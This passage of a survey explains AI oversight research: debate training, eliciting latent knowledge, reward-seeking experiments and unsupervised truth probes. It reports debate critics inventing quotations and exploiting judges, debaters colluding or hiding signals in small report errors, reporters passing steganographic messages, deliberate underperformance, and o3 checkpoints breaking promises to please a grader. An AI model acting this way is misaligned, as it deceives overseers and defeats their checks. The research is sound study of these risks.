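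Bob also has an advantage because he reads Alice's solution before he writes. He can choose the objection that works best against it, while Alice has to write a solution that will stand up to any objection. The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reducing the reward for anything longer. Bob could still reason privately at any length. However, some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain, and the judge will miss any that Bob cannot explain within the limit.

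Even short critiques were not especially honest. Bob found steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and announced catastrophic flaws in capital letters. When his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, he often did so early in training but rarely later, because he was rewarded for opposing Alice regardless of the instructions.

The researchers accept this because only Alice's first answer is meant for use after training. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Irving and colleagues had hoped both debaters would be honest, but in the DeepMind version honesty is a goal only for Alice.

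Bob's tactics were more deceptive when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. He made up quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting Alice reply helped considerably, and training under the weakened judge then nearly matched the accuracy that the normal judge had achieved without a rebuttal. Rebuttals had made no difference in the tests of finished debates on programming and puzzles, so those tests may underestimate their value in training with a weak judge.

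The researchers also tested Bob's abilities separately. When they used the known answers to reward him for classifying Alice's solutions, he learned to do it well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. He could therefore learn to recognise errors, but had trouble getting the judge to act on them. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade.

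The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and training still brought her to a similar peak accuracy. They call this a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a habit learned in earlier training.

### When the critic beats the judge

The DeepMind paper compares its results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment and found that the critic did learn to exploit the judge. The critic used harsh language to attack every solution. In one format, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

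This is the opposite of the failure without a critic. Alice on her own made the judge too lenient, while an unrestrained critic made it too harsh. A judge's verdicts become useless in either case, and the two experiments differed in several ways that affected the balance:

| | Google DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debating model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
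| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Mostly within the model's ability at the start |
| Private reasoning | Long | At most 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Length of critiques | 50–150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Last turn | Critic, or Alice when there was a rebuttal | Critic |

The DeepMind researchers emphasise the difficulty of the problems. They think Wells and colleagues had to limit their model's reasoning because it could already solve most of the problems and recognise most of the errors. The length of critiques is probably at least as important, since DeepMind's own critic dominated the game when its critiques had no length limit. The paper concludes that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

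The solver in the experiment by Wells and colleagues still improved, and with the weaker judge it improved more than a solver without a critic. This is possible because training depends on differences in reward. A judge that rejects 90% of wrong solutions and 70% of correct ones misjudges most correct solutions, but correct solutions still earn a higher reward on average. However, the published curves came from a single random seed, and DeepMind's early runs show that a dominant critic can also destroy learning.

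Judge hacking may depend on how far the judge lags behind the model being trained, or only on how good the judge is. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations by training two small models on school mathematics, without debate, against eight judges. With one pairing of model and judge, the share of answers to new problems that the judge approved rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

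Judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start ended up less thoroughly fooled. In two comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner, which counts against the first explanation. But Wang could not formally separate the two explanations with only twelve combinations of judge and model. Only one combination used a judge smaller than the model being trained, so the study is weak evidence about the situation debate is meant for.

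### From winning debates to a claim of honesty

Suppose a developer trained a model by debate and the judge remained accurate throughout. The developer would still need an argument that the model was safe to use. Such an argument, with its supporting evidence, is called a safety case. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The sketch relies on four claims:

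1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives mostly honest answers.
3. The agent stays about as honest while in use.
4. Occasional dishonest answers do little harm where the agent works.

The first claim requires training to settle on good play. The DeepMind researchers tested whether it settled by matching Alice from one stage of training against Bob from slightly earlier and later stages. Both improved at first, then levelled off after roughly 40% of training, without cycling. But training can settle on poor play, and Alice's accuracy levelled off below what she achieved with known answers.

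The first claim also depends on exploration, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes tries. A model that never tried its best arguments could therefore avoid learning to use them. Researchers call this exploration hacking when the model does it deliberately. Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained or instructed small models to underperform on some topics, and found that this behaviour took longer to remove when judges were weaker or debates were longer.

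For the second claim, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that the safety case needs a trustworthy reward signal and an answer to obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate is one proposed answer, but it has not been tested on models. The DeepMind experiment supports the claim only in part, because it measured whether Alice's final answers were correct. A correct answer can follow from bad reasoning, and a research agent could do harm through the methods it chose or what it left out of a report. Mathematics also has definite answers, and a judge may find it much harder to assess arguments about the quality of a research plan.

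Both debaters must also be trying to win. If they were already misaligned, they could cooperate to fool the judge, and the DeepMind researchers acknowledge that debate would then give no accurate signal. The researchers expect to start with a model that does not collude and to train it without rewarding collusion. The guarantee therefore depends on the model not colluding before debate training begins, and debate cannot establish this.

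The third claim concerns use after training, when Alice usually answers without a critic. She might meet kinds of task that never came up in debate, or recognise that nobody is checking. Buhl and colleagues propose to continue training while the agent is in use, so that new mistakes lead to corrections. Because corrections take time, they also need the fourth claim, that the damage possible before a correction is small, as in Christiano's analysis of low-stakes decisions. The argument therefore doesn't cover an agent that could cause a catastrophe with one false answer.

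Even a system that satisfied all four claims could communicate more than its overseers wanted. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) starts from the fact that there are usually many honest ways to win a debate. A debater can choose which true claims to make, how to frame them and what order to put them in. It can use that freedom to influence what the judge learns about another subject while still leading the judge to the right verdict.

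In a mathematical model of debate, without language models, a debater can send signals through small errors in its reports. Alice reports a probability at each step of a computation, and Bob can challenge any report. The judge rules against her only if the report is wrong by more than a small tolerance. Suppose the true probability is 50%. Alice can report slightly more to signal "yes" to an unrelated question and slightly less to signal "no". Each report is close enough to pass, and the total information she signals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

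A larger bias carries more information but also makes Alice more likely to lose the debate. Within a middle range, she can pass on a substantial amount of information without noticeably hurting her chances of winning. Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also look for small deviations that persist across several rounds. This narrows the range but gives the judge more work. It also covers only this method, so a debater could still pass on information by selecting and arranging true claims.

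## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Debate should help people judge answers they could not judge alone. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues asked what would still go wrong if debate, and every similar way of assisting people, worked perfectly. They concluded that an AI system might represent important facts about the effects of its actions that people would never discover. They explained the problem of eliciting this latent knowledge (ELK) with a story about a diamond.

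### The vault and the camera

An AI operates a vault full of sensors and machinery to protect the diamond from thieves. The owners can watch the vault through a camera but cannot follow most of what the machinery does. The AI chooses its actions much as in Christiano's builder and breaker example about predicted videos. A component called the predictor computes what the camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video people would rate highest.

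The weakness is also the same, since the best-rated plan might make the camera show a false picture or swap the diamond for a fake. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay explanation from Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. Even if the AI could easily stop him, training gives it no incentive to do so, because the photograph gets as good a rating as the diamond.

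More sensors would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might fool them all, and the owners would be in an arms race with their own security system.

The predictor can reliably predict that the camera will show a diamond after the theft only if its calculations account for the tampering. Information about the tampering must therefore be somewhere in its activations, even though no human can see it in the video. A reporter is a component that reads these activations and answers questions in ordinary language. If it answered "no" to "Is the diamond still in the room?", the owners could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

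### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

People have to supply correct answers to train the reporter, and they can do so only when they understand what happened. The obvious method is to let a weaker AI run the vault, so that its plans are easy to follow and any tampering is clumsy. People label these cases, and developers hope the reporter will also answer correctly in cases that people cannot follow.

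This method could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator reports what the predictor represents as true, while the human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the predicted video.

| What happens | What people conclude from the video | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief leaves with nothing | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes | Included |
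| The thief carries the diamond out in full view | The diamond is gone | No | No | Included |
| The thief takes the diamond and leaves a crooked photograph over the lens | The picture is fake and the diamond is gone | No | No | Included |
| The thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a flawless fake | The diamond is there | No | **Yes** | Left out |

The direct translator and the human simulator both get a perfect score in training. They differ only where tampering fools people, which is the case the owners need the reporter for. Adding more examples that people can label correctly would not favor either one. A wrong label would favor the human simulator, because it copies people's mistakes and the direct translator does not.

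Christiano and colleagues think careful labelling could keep mistakes rare enough. Developers could penalise only answers that people are confident are wrong, have another AI point out how people might be mistaken, and recheck the few labels that most affect the reporter. The harder problem is that, even with perfect labels, a reporter that predicts what people would believe can do as well in training as one that reports what the AI knows.

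To make the problem definite, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that both people and the predictor reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables, such as "the camera works" and "the picture shows a diamond", in which some variables affect the probabilities of others. The direct translator matches variables in the predictor's net to variables in the human net. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, then reasons from them as a human would.

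### Giving evaluators more knowledge

One way to make training favor a reporter that answers truthfully over one that predicts what a human would believe is to obtain correct labels for cases that would fool an ordinary observer. Christiano and colleagues tried three versions of this idea in their builder and breaker game.

In the simplest version, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, and training corrects it. But training could also produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred. That reporter would catch everything the operator tried but miss an attack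 based on physics that no human understands.

AI assistants could teach people that physics, perhaps through debate. But training a network by gradient descent to predict how proteins fold might take far fewer resources than training a system to explain why they fold that way. The safe method can only use so many resources and stay competitive, so the predictor may represent things that even people with assistants don't understand. The reporter could then learn to simulate those people.

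The third version, imitative generalization, searches directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most help them predict the videos. People would then use the improved picture to label the data. But that picture might predict the videos very well and still contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People could then use it to predict what the camera will show, but not to tell whether the diamond is safe.

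### When the model's concepts are not human ones

An ontology is the set of things that a model of the world is about. Ontology identification is the task of finding how the predictor's ontology corresponds to the human one. This is easy if the predictor records what is at every point in space, because the direct translator can find the diamond by checking each point, then report "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The predictor might instead work with atoms, or with broad social patterns that don't include individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy networks whose internal concepts have no short description in human terms.

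Their most exact example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of objects, such as one that always moves diagonally. To say whether that object is present, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that forms it, while the human simulator needs only people's rules for how objects behave. As the objects grow, the descriptions of their patterns lengthen in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules lengthen more slowly. For large enough objects, the direct translator is therefore the more complicated reporter.

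### Penalising the human simulator

Developers could also add a penalty to the training objective that favours the direct translator because of how it works. A penalty on complexity seems natural, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But this fails in the Game of Life example, because the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets bigger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

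Penalizing computation time is more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the direct translator can reuse the result, while the human simulator has to simulate a person's reasoning about the video each time. But looking up an answer could be slow in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, for example, and the human reasoning might be quick to simulate if the training questions are easy. Still, Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that hard enough questions would give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

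Another penalty exploits the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor may work out that a theft has happened before it works out the final video, so a penalty for waiting should favour a reporter that answers early. This can fail if a robber first makes the camera show a safe diamond indefinitely, and steals the diamond only if that succeeds. The predictor then works out that people will see a diamond before it works out whether the theft takes place. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as the predictor has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so will finish before the direct translator.

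Developers could also penalise reporters that work with many predictors, since the human simulator needs only the video and would work with almost any of them. Astral Codex Ten compares this to secretly playing a Klingon recording to someone who claims to translate Chinese. If the translation is as fluent as ever, the translator is a fraud. But a reporter could evade the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor, simulating a human if so, and giving nonsense answers otherwise.

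Developers could also compare answers across many cases. Suppose that repeatedly accessing a certain place in memory gives the AI a 49% chance of corrupting the camera and an independent 1% chance of really stopping the thief. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. People don't know about the effects of the memory access and consider tampering and a real rescue equally likely explanations. The human simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time, but almost never both together. Two independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time, so developers could detect the human simulator by how rarely it reports both.

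A more elaborate reporter could adjust its answers to hide such patterns. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this would often take less computation than direct translation, but they say the argument is far from conclusive.

### Ideas from a public contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals to elicit latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in prizes, including 32 main prizes. ARC's *ELK prize results* groups most of the proposals into families and gives a counterexample for each family.

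One family of proposals starts from the example of a robber who puts up a false screen in front of the camera. If the robber does this faster and faster, at some speed the screen goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The human simulator's answer then flips from "stolen" to "safe", though the event has barely changed. Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's activations change only slightly. This penalty fails if the predictor stores facts in something like sentences, because a small change to a sentence, such as adding "not", can greatly change its meaning.

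A more popular idea was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI system, for example by helping it guess the predictor's activations. If two worlds produce the same video, the human simulator gives the same answers in both, so it cannot help the second system tell them apart. But a dishonest reporter could still help by hiding information in its choice of words or in answers that people cannot check, a practice known as steganography.

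Restricting the reporter to short answers and checking them for consistency makes this harder but may not stop it. The reporter could describe an invented world that fits the video and carry a message in details the video doesn't show, such as, in ARC's extreme example, what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. The video also doesn't reveal whether someone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter might answer that question with whatever best conveys its message.

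Another proposal is to make the reporter useful to the predictor. The predictor hands part of its work to a helper that reasons in human concepts, and the reporter translates between them. A false description of the vault could still help the predictor, though it would seem useless. For example, the reporter could describe a fictional room with a computer in the corner running exactly the calculation the predictor needs. The helper would do the calculation while trying to work out what happens in the room, and the description would have almost nothing to do with the real vault.

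### What would count as a solution

Christiano and colleagues require the modified model to run about as fast as the original, do its original task about as well, and never give an answer when it unambiguously "knows" a better one. They have no formal definition of knowing, but they accept a counterexample only if the model understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and it relies on the true answer to make its predictions. Every proposal so far has failed in such clear cases, so they saw no need to settle borderline cases first.

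The questions are also limited to things people already understand. If an AI builds a strawberry atom by atom, the reporter doesn't have to decide whether the result is really a strawberry, but it must not say that somebody picked it from a plant. The authors hope this is enough for safety, because people who can tell whether they are safe can leave harder questions to their future selves. The later post *Is ELK enough?* disputes part of this, arguing that with some reasonable predictor designs, even a direct translator would say "yes" regardless of where the diamond was.

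Their general reasons for working on the worst case are especially strong here, because people would not notice a failure. A human simulator passes every test whose answer people can check, so good test results don't rule one out. They also thought that a worst-case solution could provide much of what is still needed for a reward that is safe to maximise. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists.

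As a fallback, they considered training several reporters in different ways and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A human simulator is unlikely to report a danger that people cannot see, so when reporters disagree, the one reporting tampering is more likely to be right. This helps only if at least one of them detects the problem.

### Whether training would favour the direct translator anyway

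Ordinary training might produce the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has to understand the situation anyway and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer questions. Many machine-learning researchers hold the related view that a system trained to be honest while it is still simple will stay honest, because small updates are enough to keep it that way.

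The Alignment Research Center answers this with a predictor that gradually acquires a second way of predicting the world. The second way has little influence at first, but a direct translator immediately needs a full set of new translations for it. If simulating a human is simpler than learning these translations, training may add human simulation instead. The reporter would then translate some of the predictor's knowledge honestly and simulate people for the rest.

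The broader reply from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is that failure does not need to be likely. Its contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice", but without an argument that training selects the direct translator, developers would be relying on hope. This is a good reason to want a worst-case guarantee, but it leaves open how real networks behave. Most of the counterexamples assume that simulating a human is simpler or faster than translating, and ARC admits that its example of a predictor reasoning in low-level physics is not particularly realistic. If networks store facts in a form that is easy to read, a small probe might be enough to extract them. Contrast-consistent search, an early method for finding truth in activations without labels, tested that possibility.

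### Models that side with the grader

Experiments on reinforcement learning have examined a similar ambiguity. The grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training, usually rewards what developers want, so a model that follows the grader usually behaves just like one that follows its developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished these two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

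The researchers avoided stating the grader's preferences in a prompt, because models can recognise such a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Instead, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task.

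The models were checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. It is therefore striking that it mostly stopped once it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said its developers preferred a finished task.

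The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later checkpoints more strongly favoured the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set users against leadership, which suggests that later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents in general. But the trend was weaker and less certain on some tests, and all the evidence about changes over training comes from a single run. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked, so a failure to find the effect in another model would be hard to interpret.

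The finding is evidence against the hope that training on a grader's verdicts will by default teach a model what its developers intended. But the experiment measured only behaviour and did not include a reporter trained to answer questions from the model's activations. A model that breaks its promise in order to please a grader may still represent that it is doing so, and a reporter might be able to read this.

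## Finding truth in activations without labels

A reporter that learns from people's answers may end up predicting what people would say. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by using no answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies instead on the rule that exactly one of a clear-cut statement and its negation is true. If a model represents whether statements are true, some feature of its activations should follow this rule, and Burns and colleagues expected few other features to do so.

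### Fitting a probe to a rule of logic

CCS works in five steps:

1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record its activations at the end of each.
3. Normalise the two groups separately, by subtracting the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text and the average of all the "No" activations from each "No" text. Otherwise, the most obvious difference between the two texts would be their last word.
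4. Fit a probe p, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Choose the weights that give the lowest average loss over all the questions.
5. To answer a question, take the average of p(Yes) and 1 − p(No), and answer "yes" if it is above 0.5.

The loss for one question is:

[p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + [the smaller of p(Yes) and p(No)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term is small only if at least one probability is close to 0. Here are four invented results for the question about cats:

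| p(Yes) | p(No) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

The last row has by far the lowest loss but gives the wrong answer. A probe that gets every question wrong can have as low a loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe with its answers as given and with them reversed, and kept the better result, so reported accuracy cannot fall below 50%.

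They also describe a way to tell, without labels, which side holds the true statements. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one of them is false, so the claim that both are true is also false. The side where this combined claim falls is therefore the false side. This works only if the model also represents the truth of combined claims.

### A smaller problem than the original

Christiano and colleagues wanted a reporter that could answer any question and withstand every counterexample. CCS answers only yes-or-no questions that somebody has written out for the model. It relies on a consistency property that its inventors hoped little besides truth would satisfy, without an argument that no counterexample exists. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this change, describing the original problem as a worst-case theoretical one and theirs as an empirical one on which current models allow progress.

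Logical consistency does not distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator, because neither claims both that the diamond is in the vault and that it is not. CCS also requires the model to assess whether a statement is true while processing it, and Burns and colleagues say it is unclear when models do so.

### What the probe recovered

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, with tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones and choosing the right ending for a story. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels.

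Most of the four-point gain came from one model, T5, where accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. The average gain on the other four was under two points, and on one of them CCS was slightly less accurate than the model's own answers. Still, it was surprising in 2022 that a method could match the accuracy of a model's answers without labels or access to those answers.

The CCS probe drew on more than what the model was about to say. In one test on product reviews, Burns and colleagues arranged the text so that the model's output was not very informative. A classifier based on that output was right 71.6% of the time, while CCS was right 93.7%.

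Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This affected only one model much. Its own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from the model giving answers that differed from what it represented internally. None of their tests involved a model that actively lied.

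Another of their results suggests that the rule of logic contributed little. Burns and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the direction along which data vary most, to the differences between the paired activations. This method didn't use the CCS loss, and it reached 70.1%, about a point below CCS.

### Any yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

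A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not single out truth. Suppose h is any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. They considered a probe with p(Yes) = h and p(No) = 1 − h.

- The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0.
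- The second term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h. Since h is either 0 or 1, one of these is 0, so the second term is 0 as well.

The loss is therefore zero, its minimum, for every question, and the probe's answer is always h. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Are bats birds?" has 12, so this probe answers "yes" to both with perfect consistency.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. If the loss is slightly corrected to treat 0 and 1 alike, it stays the same when both of a probe's probabilities for each question in any chosen set are replaced with one minus their value. One can therefore turn any probe's answers into any other pattern of answers without changing the loss.

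The theorems show only that such probes exist. A weighted sum of activations may be unable to express most of them, and training may not find the ones it can express. In practice, the probe will find some feature that is prominent in the activations, but the loss does not require that feature to be truth.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the end of the others. PCA and a clustering method sorted the prompts by the added word, and did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With CCS, the result depended on the random starting point, but many probes identified the added word every time.

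Real data are unlikely to contain anything so odd, so in another experiment the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. All the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

In a subtler version, the task was to name the topic of a text, and the prompt never gave Alice's opinion of that text. It only showed earlier examples in which she named the topic correctly unless it was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answer here.

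The probes may have produced these results without finding a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the prompt states her opinion, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the last word matches the word she used. A model trained to follow instructions was also harder to distract. Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before its probes followed it, and the subtler version had no such effect. Probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the right answer was present in the activations.

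Even without a distraction, accuracy on a set of questions about common misconceptions improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally. A method that identifies what a model knows should not depend on the wording of the prompt.

Collin Burns had already responded to this kind of objection by suggesting that a model might contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. But even a short list might contain both the model's own view and that of a well-informed person, and researchers would again have to tell a direct translator from a human simulator.

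Others tried to remove the distracting features. CCS subtracts the most prominent difference, the final "Yes" or "No", and assumes that the next most prominent is truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) sorts the pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, which should also remove features such as Banana or Shed. This helps with features that form clear clusters, but truth still has to be the most prominent feature left.

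### Whether a probe measures belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". With the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the probes easily achieved a low loss but were only 50–57% accurate. Most had learned to detect negation. One gave an average of 0.99 to sentences without "not" and 0.01 to sentences with it, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't depend on whether the sentences are true.

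Normalisation should have prevented this. The published figures are for a probe with an extra layer of artificial neurons, which can use differences that remain after the two groups have been given the same average and spread. This may partly explain the result, though Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes for the other designs they tried. They accept that a better normalisation probably exists.

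Their deeper objection is that better consistency checks would not be enough. For example, the opposite of the feature "true and commonly believed" is "false or not commonly believed", and the probabilities of the two always add up to 1. Requiring a probe to obey every law of probability would rule out some features, but not this one.

They also argue that the probe's outputs don't measure the model's confidence. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a statement. A probe that outputs 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation has a loss of 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 regardless of the model's confidence. At best, the probe can show whether the model treats the statement as more likely true or false.

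A probe's accurate answers may not be what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong, then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them, since he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate answers from information that the model never uses as a judgement of truth. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann propose that a pattern of activations counts as a belief only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it to do its task, and it can be mistaken. Contrast-consistent search tests none of these conditions directly, and high accuracy is evidence only for the first.

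They consider it an open empirical question whether language models have beliefs, since keeping track of what is true could well help a model predict text. Measuring belief has remained difficult, and Cooney (2026) concludes in *Did you lie?* that newer lie detectors still cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### Labels that predict one another

The most successful descendant of CCS does not use activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a whole set of examples so that the labels fit together, then train the model on its own labels. They call the method internal coherence maximization (ICM). It gives each possible set of labels a score:

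α × (sum of the log-probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

The model assigns each label a probability given all the other labelled examples. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness. The weight α usually starts at 50.

One of their illustrations has four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The probabilities below are invented:

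| Labels, in order | Probability of each label given the others | 50 × sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.4 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| All true | 0.99 | −2.0 | 4 | −6.0 |

The first set, which follows the ordinary meaning of "harmless", scores much higher than the second. But labelling everything true scores higher still, because identical labels are easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is small. (There are two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each in both directions.) ICM therefore also repairs contradictions. It starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, fixes any contradiction this creates, and usually keeps the change only if the score improves.

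| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on labels from people or an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per example) |

ICM also did well at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task people do poorly. It was right about 80% of the time, the same as training on the correct answers, while human annotators got 60%. This test is closer to the purpose of eliciting latent knowledge than the others, because the model evidently had information that people lacked.

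Wen and colleagues then used a variant of the method to train a reward model, which they used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they measure agreement with Anthropic's usual standard, and people might not find the two assistants equally good.

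ICM fails when developers want a concept that the model would not naturally apply. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to pick the better poem, and its labels were no better than guesses. Nobody could have done better without being told about the sun, but the example shows that ICM finds the concept that best fits the task description and the model's existing habits.

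*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats coherence as a preference for labels that are simple to describe given what the model learned in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. The paper proves that choosing labels this way works when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generates the data. The labelling step needs no supervision, but pretraining has in effect supplied some. If the pretraining text led a model to predict what people believe more readily than what is true, a coherent set of labels could match people's beliefs instead of the truth.

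Related methods have the same weakness. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes work that rewards a model for being confident, or for giving the answer most of its attempts agree on. Either reward would also reinforce a mistake the model makes confidently and often.

### Tests with a more obvious feature than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. In most of these benchmarks, truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested CCS, PCA and several other methods. In place of ICM, they used a substitute that takes less compute, in which a model labels examples and then uses those labels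 as a guide for the next round.

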